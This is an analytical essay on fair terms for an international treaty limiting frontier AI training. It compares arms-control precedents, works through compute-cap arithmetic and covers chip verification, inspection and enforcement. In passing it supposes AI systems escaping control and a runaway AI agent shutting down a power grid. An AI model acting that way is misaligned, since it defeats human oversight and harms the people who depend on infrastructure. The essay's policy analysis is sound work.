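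Washington and Moscow could agree to ban chemical weapons because they had nuclear ones, and their chemical stockpiles had become a dangerous nuisance to store. Egypt has refused to join the Convention while Israel, which signed but never ratified it, stays outside the NPT. In Egypt's view, the ban would take away a weapon it could build and leave Israel with one Egypt lacks. Ukraine might see a worldwide ban on autonomous drones similarly, since the ban would weaken an army short of soldiers and aircraft more than an air force with hundreds of piloted jets.

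An identical ban is easiest to agree on when the strong states do not much want what it forbids. A rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch probably meets that condition, but a ban on training anything larger than today's frontier models does not.

### Equal ceilings

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, set the same three limits for both countries. Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) lists them as 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The two arsenals were already about the same size, so neither government had to justify to its generals a lower limit than its rival's.

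The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a bad deal, and his under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate while China was building up its forces without limits. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) adds that Russia wanted any new treaty to cover Britain and France as well.

It is hard to set one warhead limit that would suit the United States, Russia and China. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 warheads each, and China has an estimated 600. If all three accepted New START's ceiling, China could more than double its arsenal and still comply. A ceiling of 600 total warheads per country would require the other two to scrap about 85 per cent of theirs. A freeze at present numbers would hold China to less than a sixth of what either of the others has. China still refuses to negotiate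 because of that gap, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026).

Nothing has replaced New START. In February Russia offered to observe the old limits for a time, and negotiators agreed that new talks should start soon. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the United States and Russia were not talking (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but this shared aim sets no limits on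 weapons.

If the United States and China both think they are close in AI capability, an equal ceiling on training could suit them for the same reason New START once suited the United States and Russia. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The same ceiling would do less for India, which may not reach the permitted level for years.

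### Fixed ratios

A ratio lets unequal parties stay unequal by an agreed amount. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the three largest navies in the ratio 5:5:3, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. It allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The treaty stopped an expensive building race, and Scher and colleagues point out that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships to comply.

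The rationale for Japan's smaller share was that the American navy had two oceans to cover and the British navy an empire, whereas Japan could keep its fleet near home. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. But Japan's negotiators had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, and they settled for 60 partly because American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and knew the lowest share their government would accept.

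Many Japanese officers resented the Washington Naval Treaty's ratio as a ranking of nations, whatever its military logic. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the treaty. At a conference in London, it demanded the same limit as the United States and Britain, and it walked out in January 1936 when they refused. The treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

The ratio also had a technical weakness, because the treaty set no total for cruisers. The navies therefore competed in building large ones until a second treaty capped them in 1930.

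For AI, a drafter could write a 5:1 ratio into a treaty, based on the American and Chinese shares of the world's computing power. China would have good reason to see this ratio as Japan saw 5:3. The ratio would also go out of date much sooner, because a battleship took years to build, while Finke notes that one developer completed a frontier data centre in around four months.

### Two classes of state

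The NPT sets different rules for nuclear-weapon states and all other states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it tested its first device a little over two years before that date. India first tested a device in 1974, so it can never qualify, however many weapons it builds.

The two classes' promises also differ in how easily anyone can check them. An inspector can find out whether Brazil has diverted plutonium to a bomb. It is much harder to show that the United States has broken its Article VI promise to negotiate on disarmament, because that promise sets no numerical target or deadline.

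India objects to the cut-off date itself, arguing that no principle makes a bomb tested in 1964 more acceptable than one tested in 1974. The date only reflects which states had already tested a bomb when the treaty was drafted. After India's tests of 1998, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Defenders of the treaty reply that the realistic alternative in 1968 was a world with more nuclear powers, and that Argentina is safer if Brazil has no bomb, regardless of what weapons the United States keeps.

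The disarmament promise has had some value. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) puts the total at 12,241 in January 2025. But the cuts came mainly from bargains between Washington and Moscow, none of the five has disarmed, and some nuclear-armed states are now adding weapons.

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The last dispute was about Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli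 attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

Observers disagree about how much the unequal bargain contributed to the 11th NPT Review Conference's failure to reach consensus. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes several countries as ready to obstruct and the five nuclear powers as divided. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames those five for the lack of meaningful new steps on disarmament.

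Goodman is probably right about what stopped the conference on its last day, but the final draft already required little of the nuclear powers. Inter Press Service found that it weakened much of the wording on their obligations, and Geo News reports that it no longer called for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START. The treaty remains in force, and the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found states still divided over disarmament, proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

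An AI treaty could copy the design of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one sentence, by letting any country whose companies had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before 1 January 2027 keep training such models and forbidding all other countries to do so. India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it divides states in this way.

### Later duties and aid

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also treats two groups of states differently, but it puts the heavier duty on rich states, which had used most of the chemicals that destroy ozone. Industrial countries had until 1996 to stop nearly all production of CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year had until 2010.

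China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. In 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund that would pay the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and both countries joined within two years. Seven developing and seven industrial countries run the fund, and neither group can outvote the other. Every UN member now belongs to the Protocol, which is not true of any arms control treaty.

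The delay did limited damage because developing countries used few of these chemicals, and the 0.3-kilogram condition kept heavy users from claiming extra time. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. A training ceiling, however, would have to start everywhere on the same day, because if a treaty exempted poor countries from it for ten years, an American company could build its next data centre in one of them. Extra time makes more sense for administrative duties, such as setting up a regulator or registering smaller data centres, and a fund could pay the staff.

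### One law for both sides of a war

While those five treaties limit what states may have or produce, the law of war limits what armies may do. It binds both sides alike, whoever started the war. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers have the same duty not to attack civilians, and neither country may try a captured soldier merely for having fought. The preamble to Additional Protocol I rules out any distinction based on the causes of a war.

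Nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If only aggressors had to obey the rules, each side would call the other the aggressor and neither would obey. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that the law treats soldiers on both sides as equals when they are not morally equal, because those who fight for an unjust cause have no moral right to kill people defending themselves. But he accepts equal legal rules for now, since no court can settle during a war which side is right.

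A limit on targeting software should follow this model. If the victim of aggression could suspend the limit, both armies would claim to be the victim on the first day of the war, and civilians in both countries would lose their protection.

Under the law of war, the same duty can also require more of stronger armed forces. Protocol I requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to check that a target is military. An army with satellites and hours of drone video can check more than a militia with binoculars, so it must do more. A treaty could similarly require armed forces to test their AI as thoroughly as they feasibly can. It would also need a minimum standard for everyone, because otherwise a careless army could claim it lacked the means to test.

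### One cap and three countries

Suppose a treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Assume that one H100 chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about half its rated maximum at 16-bit precision and slightly faster than the 400 trillion assumed in earlier examples. Then:

training time in seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 5 × 10¹⁴)

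| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 16 | 4 years | About 400 years |

Suppose a leading state's main developer has 100,000 chips, a middle power has 1,000 and a poor state has 16. The leading state's developer trained its current model with 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to train a larger one. Under the cap, the developer would have to stop the new run after 5.6 hours. The poor state would need four years to reach the cap, so its researchers could carry on as before. The leading state's diplomats could fairly say that the rule was aimed at their country, even though it was worded the same for every state.

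The other two states could answer that the leader still has its current model. The draft would let existing models stay in use and let developers train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP, which would take the leader's chips 33 minutes. The middle power could never legally train a model with as much compute as the leader used for the one it already sells. The cap would therefore prevent the leader from training its next model but protect its present advantage.

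How long that advantage lasts depends on how quickly research reduces the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's 10²⁶ in a little over four years, and the middle power could catch up without breaking the cap. But dangerous models would also need less compute. The draft restricts research to prevent this, and those restrictions would preserve the leader's advantage for much longer. A drafter who wants the cap to keep working therefore has to make it fair by some means other than letting research continue.

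### Adding to the cap

One way is to limit use as well as training. The treaty could forbid every state to use a model above the cap to choose targets or break into foreign networks. The leader would give up much of the military value of its existing models, and its rivals would benefit most. A hospital in Nairobi that rents the same model would lose nothing. A ban on running such models at all would be more equal between armed forces, but the hospital would lose its software too. Either version would be harder to check than a limit on training, because the same chips can serve a hospital and an air force on the same day.

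Shared access would help the poor state most. Suppose the leader had to lend other members 1 per cent of its developer's computing time. That equals 1,000 chips running all year, which is enough for about 16 training runs at the cap. The leader would give up little, while a country with 16 chips could finish a training run in 23 days instead of four years. The middle power would gain less, because it can already train at that scale and its own companies might lose customers.

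Borrowers would still depend on the leader, which could cut them off over an unrelated dispute. A committee like the one that runs the Montreal fund, rather than the leader, could decide who receives computing time. But the chips would still be in the leader's territory unless it agreed to put some elsewhere.

The treaty could also raise the cap in stages, as Finke proposes. The first stage of his plan would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions developers must meet before the cap rises. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

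A cap that can rise gives the leader a reason to sign, because the leader might eventually be allowed to train its next model. But each increase would help the state with the most chips first. If the cap rose to 10²⁵ FLOP, the leader would reach it in 56 hours, the middle power in 231 days and the poor state in 40 years. The treaty should therefore increase the shared computing time whenever it raises the cap.

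### Testing a draft

**Would each party accept the rule if positions were reversed?** American negotiators could imagine that China had the 10²⁶ model and the 100,000 chips. If they would then insist on limits to military use, they should expect China to insist on the same. The American chip rule of November 2026 fails this test because no American government would accept that a Texas company needed Beijing's permission to rent computers in Malaysia.

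The reversal test is limited because a state that imagines itself as the leader may reject any rule that burdens the leader. Its refusal shows only that the rule is a burden. Drafters learn more by asking themselves whether they would sign as the weakest party. They should also ask this about each clause, because a treaty with a fair ceiling can have an unfair inspection clause.

To test whether a limit freezes a lead, a drafter can assume that every state obeys it and estimate how long a follower would need to catch up. The middle power would need about four years under the cap alone, but might never catch up if the cap were combined with an effective research ban. The NPT does freeze a lead, since India cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty however long it waits.

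**Does the limit exempt the states that wrote it?** Exemptions rarely name a country. They are more likely to be a date set just after those states' own tests, a threshold set just above their own plans, or a right of approval that only they hold. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, runs above a certain size would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Brazil would therefore need both countries' consent for a large run, but would have no power to stop one in Texas. Adding an inspector from another member state, chosen by lot, would reduce the imbalance.

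**Does a national security exception undo the limit?** The 1947 trade agreement (GATT) lets a government take certain actions "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and the United States has long argued that only the government concerned can judge whether they are necessary. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice contrasted that wording with a treaty between the United States and Nicaragua that allowed measures "necessary" for the same purpose. Because that treaty lacked the words "it considers", the Court could decide for itself whether the measures were necessary.

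The ban on chemical weapons is the same for every state, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an international inspection that may threaten national security. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In a treaty on strategic AI, an exception as broad as the EU's would exempt most of what the treaty is meant to limit. If governments will not sign without an exception, the drafter should list the exempt activities, require a state to give notice each time it relies on the exception, and let someone other than that state decide whether it applies.

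### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that some fair terms are available only while nobody knows who will end up with power. They call this uncertainty the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. The United States and China could promise now that whichever first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one has won, it has no incentive to share.

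The preference for a sure share makes sense if the first fifth of the world's resources matters more to a government than the last fifth. If, for example, a government values a share *s* at √*s*, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth about 0.45 to it, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. Such a government should accept any guaranteed share above *p*², where *p* is the chance it gives itself of winning.

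Now suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning and China 20, and both know it. The United States should accept any share above 64 per cent, and China any share above 4, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But they can no longer agree to an equal split, because the leader should accept half only if it puts its own chance of winning below about 71 per cent. As the leader grows more confident, the terms on offer get worse for its rival, and if it is certain of winning, no deal is possible.

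The two governments may also disagree about the odds. If American leaders put their chance of winning at 90 per cent and Chinese leaders put theirs at 60, they would demand shares of at least 81 and 36 per cent. No deal could satisfy both, because the demands total more than 100 per cent. Overconfidence on both sides can therefore prevent a deal while the race is still undecided.

That may be close to the present situation. A lead of seven months is short enough to lose, but Trump says the United States is far ahead, and many in China expect their own chip industry to make American controls irrelevant. Equal terms between the two countries seem difficult now, but still possible. A surprising Chinese model or a serious accident at an American laboratory could make both governments less confident within weeks. Any bargain should also provide some benefit immediately, such as shared access,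 because a promise to share after winning is easy to break.

That time has passed for most other countries. Kenya, the United States and China all know that Kenya will not win this race, so uncertainty about the winner gives neither the United States nor China a reason to offer Kenya fair terms. But nobody knows whose power grid a runaway AI agent will shut down first, or whose model thieves will steal. Rules on warning other states, helping them after an attack and paying for the damage are therefore a good place to insist on equal terms, since the United States might need them as much as Kenya.

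### Unequal rules with an end date

Some unequal rules may be justified for a time. When an AI treaty takes effect, perhaps only the United States and China will have enough people who can judge whether a large training run is safe. Their inspectors could reasonably start work while other members train their own. If smaller states rejected every unequal rule, there might be no limit, and those states would be less able than the leading states to protect themselves from the results.

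The main objection is that states with a temporary privilege tend to keep it, as the five nuclear powers did under the NPT. But developing countries' extra time to phase out CFCs ended in 2010. The Montreal Protocol set a timetable that these countries could not extend by themselves. Anyone could also check the reasons for the delay by looking up how much of the chemicals a country used and what it could afford.

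A drafter should accept a reason for treating states unequally only if it can stop being true. For example, if the reason is that only two countries have trained inspectors, the treaty can say how many inspectors from other countries would end the unequal treatment. The claim that the leading powers are more responsible doesn't meet this standard, because those powers would decide when it no longer applied.

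The end date should also apply to the privilege, not the limit. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. If the cap and the special rights of the United States and China expired together, the other members would have to renew the rights to keep the cap. States without nuclear weapons faced much the same choice over extending the NPT in 1995, because rejecting the privileges of the five nuclear powers would have put the whole treaty at risk.

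## Inspecting and enforcing the limit against strong states

A treaty that sets the same limit for Brazil and the United States still treats them unequally if inspectors visit only Brazil or if only Brazil would face consequences for a breach. Nuclear and chemical arms control have had both problems.

### Who has to let inspectors in

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), makes inspection unequal. Article III requires only members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's inspection system, on all their peaceful nuclear work. The five nuclear powers have volunteered some civilian sites, but each decides what to offer. The agency inspects only a few of those sites because it has little to learn from inspecting states already known to have nuclear weapons.

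That excuse would not work for a ceiling on training, because the leading states would be the most able to break it. Inspectors barred from Texas could spend years in São Paulo and learn little about whether states were complying with the ceiling.

New START was more equal, because the United States and Russia could each make 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's bases. Together they made 328 before the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, and six months later it suspended the treaty. Reciprocal visits give a government a reason to open its bases, because if it refuses, it can no longer inspect its rival's. Once Russia decided it could do without inspections, the United States could do little except withhold its own data in return.

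The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection rules on paper. Any party can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory where it suspects a breach. The inspected state may not refuse, though it may shield unrelated secrets. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. In nearly thirty years, no state has asked for a challenge inspection. A government that did would have to reveal some of its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might face a similar demand in return.

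A 1998 American law further weakens the right to inspect by letting the president refuse an inspection on security grounds. If China asked to see a laboratory in Maryland, the president could keep the inspectors out, which would be legal under American law but would break the treaty. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. A small country could pass an identical law, but it would find the consequences of using it much harder to bear.

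The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would make challenge inspections easier to block than the chemical treaty does. Every member of the draft's Executive Council would have to agree to an inspection, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. It would be better to copy the chemical treaty's rule and let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects. The treaty could also require each party to accept a fixed number of visits a year to randomly chosen sites. These visits would not require an accusation and would be as routine in the United States as in Brazil.

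### Counting chips and finding data centres

To check a limit on training, inspectors have to find out whether a state has told the truth about its declared chips and whether it is hiding others. Finding hidden chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Even when inspectors know who owns a chip, they still have to find out which building it is in.

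New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories can make them. An inspector at TSMC could record each chip as it left the production line, and other inspectors could check that it arrived at a declared site. This works only while production stays concentrated, and China is building its own supply chain.

Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place beside such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a government might succeed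 in deliberately hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Whether that matters depends on where the treaty sets its ceiling. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a hidden site takes this long to reach three possible ceilings:

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.3 years | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 56 hours | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 231 days |

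Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site too small for satellites to recognise could break in under a month. Koopmanschap and Barten examine two other proposals that would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which a hidden site could hardly reach unless it were enormous. The higher ceiling is easier to check but permits models that the lower one is meant to prevent.

Any ceiling also gets harder to check over time. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after four years about a dozen chips could match what 1,000 can do today, and that is too few for satellites to find.

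### Confirming where chips are

Inspectors can visit and count the chips that a state has declared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection as established and highly effective, though costly and intrusive. Inspectors can still be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled chips to China and set out dummy servers, with the right labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to count. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. To detect dummy servers, inspectors should switch machines on as well as read their labels.

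Two newer methods need fewer visits. The first measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not pass this test with a server in Singapore, which is nearly four times as far away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another chip cannot answer for it. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method cannot locate a chip that is switched off or in transit, and a smuggler who took over one of the servers could fake the result.

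The second is to pick a chip's serial number at random and tell its owner to deliver the chip within a day or two. An owner who had smuggled it to another country would struggle to get it back in time. The disruption should be small, since one study of 1,056 chips found that operators already replace about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults.

Both methods could serve a treaty, but Avellar and Grunewald designed them to enforce American export controls, with the United States as the only inspector. Owners would deliver their chips to an American embassy or trade office, and American companies would run the servers. Under an equal treaty, chips in the United States would have to respond to servers outside American control, and American companies would have to hand over chips at a foreign inspector's request. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported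 chips, passed a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously in March 2026. It applies only to exports, so it would provide no information about chips that never leave the United States.

### Confirming what chips are used for

Finding a chip is easier than finding out what it is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence. The three technical sources are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three human sources are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

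The technical methods mostly work by accounting. A site's operator declares what its chips ran, and inspectors compare the total with what the chips could have done. They also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers they trust, to check that the results match. For example, a site with 10,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the declared work came to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the missing 8 per cent would be enough for a forbidden run of 10²⁴. The chips might also have been idle during that time, so inspectors would want power meters to check.

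Meter readings are weak evidence by themselves because an operator can make forbidden training look like permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests letting inspectors see the code for a short period while they record the site's power use and network traffic. They could then leave and check whether later readings still matched the approved work.

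None of the technical methods is ready to catch a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to evade them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure features inside chips would take two to five years, and say they know of little progress since. Until those features are ready, they would rely on inspectors who stay at each site, and would require the operator to switch the chips off where inspectors gave too little assurance.

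Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start now, because they need no new technology. Few people can build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, and that only hundreds are critical. Their draft would also restrict research, which is harder to detect by satellite than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, including automated code reviews and sting operations.

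How well these methods work depends on what happens to whistleblowers. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs of the weapons programme there. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and took him by force to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. An engineer in California who reported a secret training run at a private company could probably rely on a lawyer and a newspaper, but one at a military laboratory in the United States or China would risk prison. Scher and colleagues would require states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though this would help only those who could get out of the country.

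| Method | State of readiness | Secrets at risk | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | In use | Customers and quantities | Forged papers, unknown owners |
| Satellite images | In use | Few | Small or disguised sites |
| Counting chips on site | In use | Layout and equipment | Dummy servers |
| Timing a chip's replies | Prototype | Location | Chips switched off, captured servers |
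| Features inside chips | Years of work left | Models, data and code | Hidden flaws in the chip |
| Taps and power sensors | Research needed | Models, data and code | Disguised work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready | Whatever the person knows | Loyalty and fear |

The methods that reveal most about how a chip is used also put the most valuable secrets at risk. Someone who copied a frontier model during an inspection would gain years of work. Baker and colleagues therefore propose analysing the data on site, using equipment that both sides have vetted and that reports only whether the work complied. This protects the owner's secrets if the equipment is sound, but each government would suspect the other of tampering with it.

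Secrecy also threatens equal treatment. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sites that are sensitive for national security, with less physical access for foreign inspectors. They admit that members might see this as unfair. The United States and China have far more such sites than anyone else, so the lighter checks would mostly apply to them. The treaty could set the same limit for every state on how many chips it may put under lighter checks.

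### Why software in weapons is harder to check

Arms inspectors usually measure something physical, such as the number of missiles or the weight of a truck, and another expert can repeat the measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent test that would reveal a harmful result before it happens. Researchers are trying to explain how models reach their answers, but experts don't yet accept these explanations as conclusive.

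Some military AI is harder to detect than a large training run, which needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The program that lets a drone recognise a tank can be small enough to run on the drone, and an army may be able to train it with so few chips that no compute threshold applies. An inspector who tested the drone could not know what software it would carry a few days later. Armies also have a good reason to refuse inspection, because an enemy who had studied the program could learn how to paint a tank so that the drone ignored it.

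Inspectors can still check whether a drone has a radio link. Without one, it cannot wait for a human to approve its target. An army could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved version of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program but does not reveal its contents. After a strike on a bus, investigators could compare the fingerprint with the software in the drones that had not yet flown. That would show whether the army had used the version it had approved, but not whether that version could tell a bus from a troop carrier.

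### Who employs the inspectors

Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other's bases. Each inspector was openly loyal to one side, but neither side was at a disadvantage because both sent inspectors. The arrangement is less attractive to a country that the great powers inspect but that has no inspectors of its own to send in return.

Scher and colleagues propose that an international technical body coordinate most of the work. But the United States and China would interview researchers and supply the auditors working inside high-risk organisations, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries. An Indian company would in effect be opening its laboratory to two foreign governments, each with competing companies at home.

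The UN inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show the risk of using inspectors whom governments lend and keep paying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the mission to spy on Iraq's government, which went well beyond looking for forbidden weapons. Iraq had made this accusation for years, and the reports made its obstruction look more reasonable than it was. The UN itself paid the inspectors on its next mission.

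Private auditors would be quicker to hire. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US Commerce Department could accredit them, because its own export agency has too few staff. But if inspected companies chose and paid their auditors, strict auditors would lose customers to lenient ones.

An international staff on fixed salaries, drawn from many countries, is the best of these choices for a limit meant to bind everyone. The agency employing them would still have to compete with AI companies for people who understand frontier models, and most candidates would have worked for one of those companies. States often have a say in which inspectors are sent. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the inspected and the requesting state would approve the team for a challenge inspection.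 An AI treaty should limit how many inspectors a state may reject.

### From publicity to force

When inspectors find a breach, the mildest response is to announce it. Finke expects a great power to face few material penalties for breaking an AI agreement, so its reputation would be its main reason to comply. If the inspectorate can publish its findings without a vote, it can announce a breach without anyone's permission. Publicity is also the only response that harms a strong state as much as a weak one, and it sometimes harms the strong state more, because a strong state has more agreements that depend on others trusting it.

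The next step is to withdraw the benefits of membership. In April 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right to vote after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. An AI treaty that lent computing time to poorer members could stop lending it to a member that cheated. That would badly hurt a borrower such as Kenya but would not affect the United States, which would be the lender. To penalize the leading states this way, the treaty would need to give them benefits they could lose, such as the right to inspect each other.

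The force of trade measures depends on who trades with whom. The small Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda won a case at the World Trade Organization in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. Two years later, an arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. The United States never lifted the restrictions as Antigua wanted, and Antigua has hardly used its right to retaliate for fear of damaging its own economy. If an American company broke the AI limit and harmed Antigua, a right to retaliate would probably be just as little help.

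The Security Council imposes the sanctions that every state must apply, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. A permanent member can also veto the enforcement of a court judgment against itself. In June 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must stop arming the contra rebels and pay compensation. Article 94 of the UN Charter lets a state that has won a case ask the Council to enforce the judgment, and Nicaragua did so in October. Eleven members voted for a draft resolution that only called for full and immediate compliance, and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it with the only vote against.

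The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain only from Council votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Article 94 is in a different chapter. Nicaragua then went to the General Assembly, which voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance but could not compel it. In 1988 Congress ended military aid to the contras, largely because of American politics and a regional peace plan. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim for compensation in 1991, and the United States never paid.

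A permanent member could also veto enforcement of a court ruling that it had broken an AI treaty. The veto can protect its friends too. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

Force is the most severe enforcement measure. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone building superintelligence. The state that acted would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Most states reject a right to strike in self-defence against a danger that is not imminent. Members could waive their own objections by signing the treaty, but a state outside it would not have consented to such strikes.

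Force is also the most unequal step. The United States could bomb a data centre in a country without nuclear weapons, but nobody could safely bomb one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Because the treaty would require every member to register where its chips are, an attacker could use the register to find targets. A weak state might reasonably refuse to register its chips without a promise that nobody would attack inspected sites.

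### How states have treated nuclear programmes

Nuclear history suggests that the response to a breach depends a good deal on who commits it.

| State | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Ran a secret programme as an NPT member, exposed in 1991 | Sanctions, inspections, and an invasion in 2003 over weapons it no longer had |
| Iran | Hid enrichment work as an NPT member, exposed in 2002 | UN sanctions from 2006, a deal in 2015, sanctions again from 2025, and bombing in 2025 and 2026 |
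| North Korea | Left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | UN sanctions, but no attack |
| South Korea | Admitted in 2004 to secret laboratory experiments as an NPT member | The IAEA's board expressed serious concern and did not refer it to the Security Council |
| India | Never joined, and tested in 1974 and 1998 | Condemnation and short-lived American sanctions, then access to nuclear trade from 2008 |
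| Israel | Never joined, and has never confirmed its arsenal | No UN sanctions |

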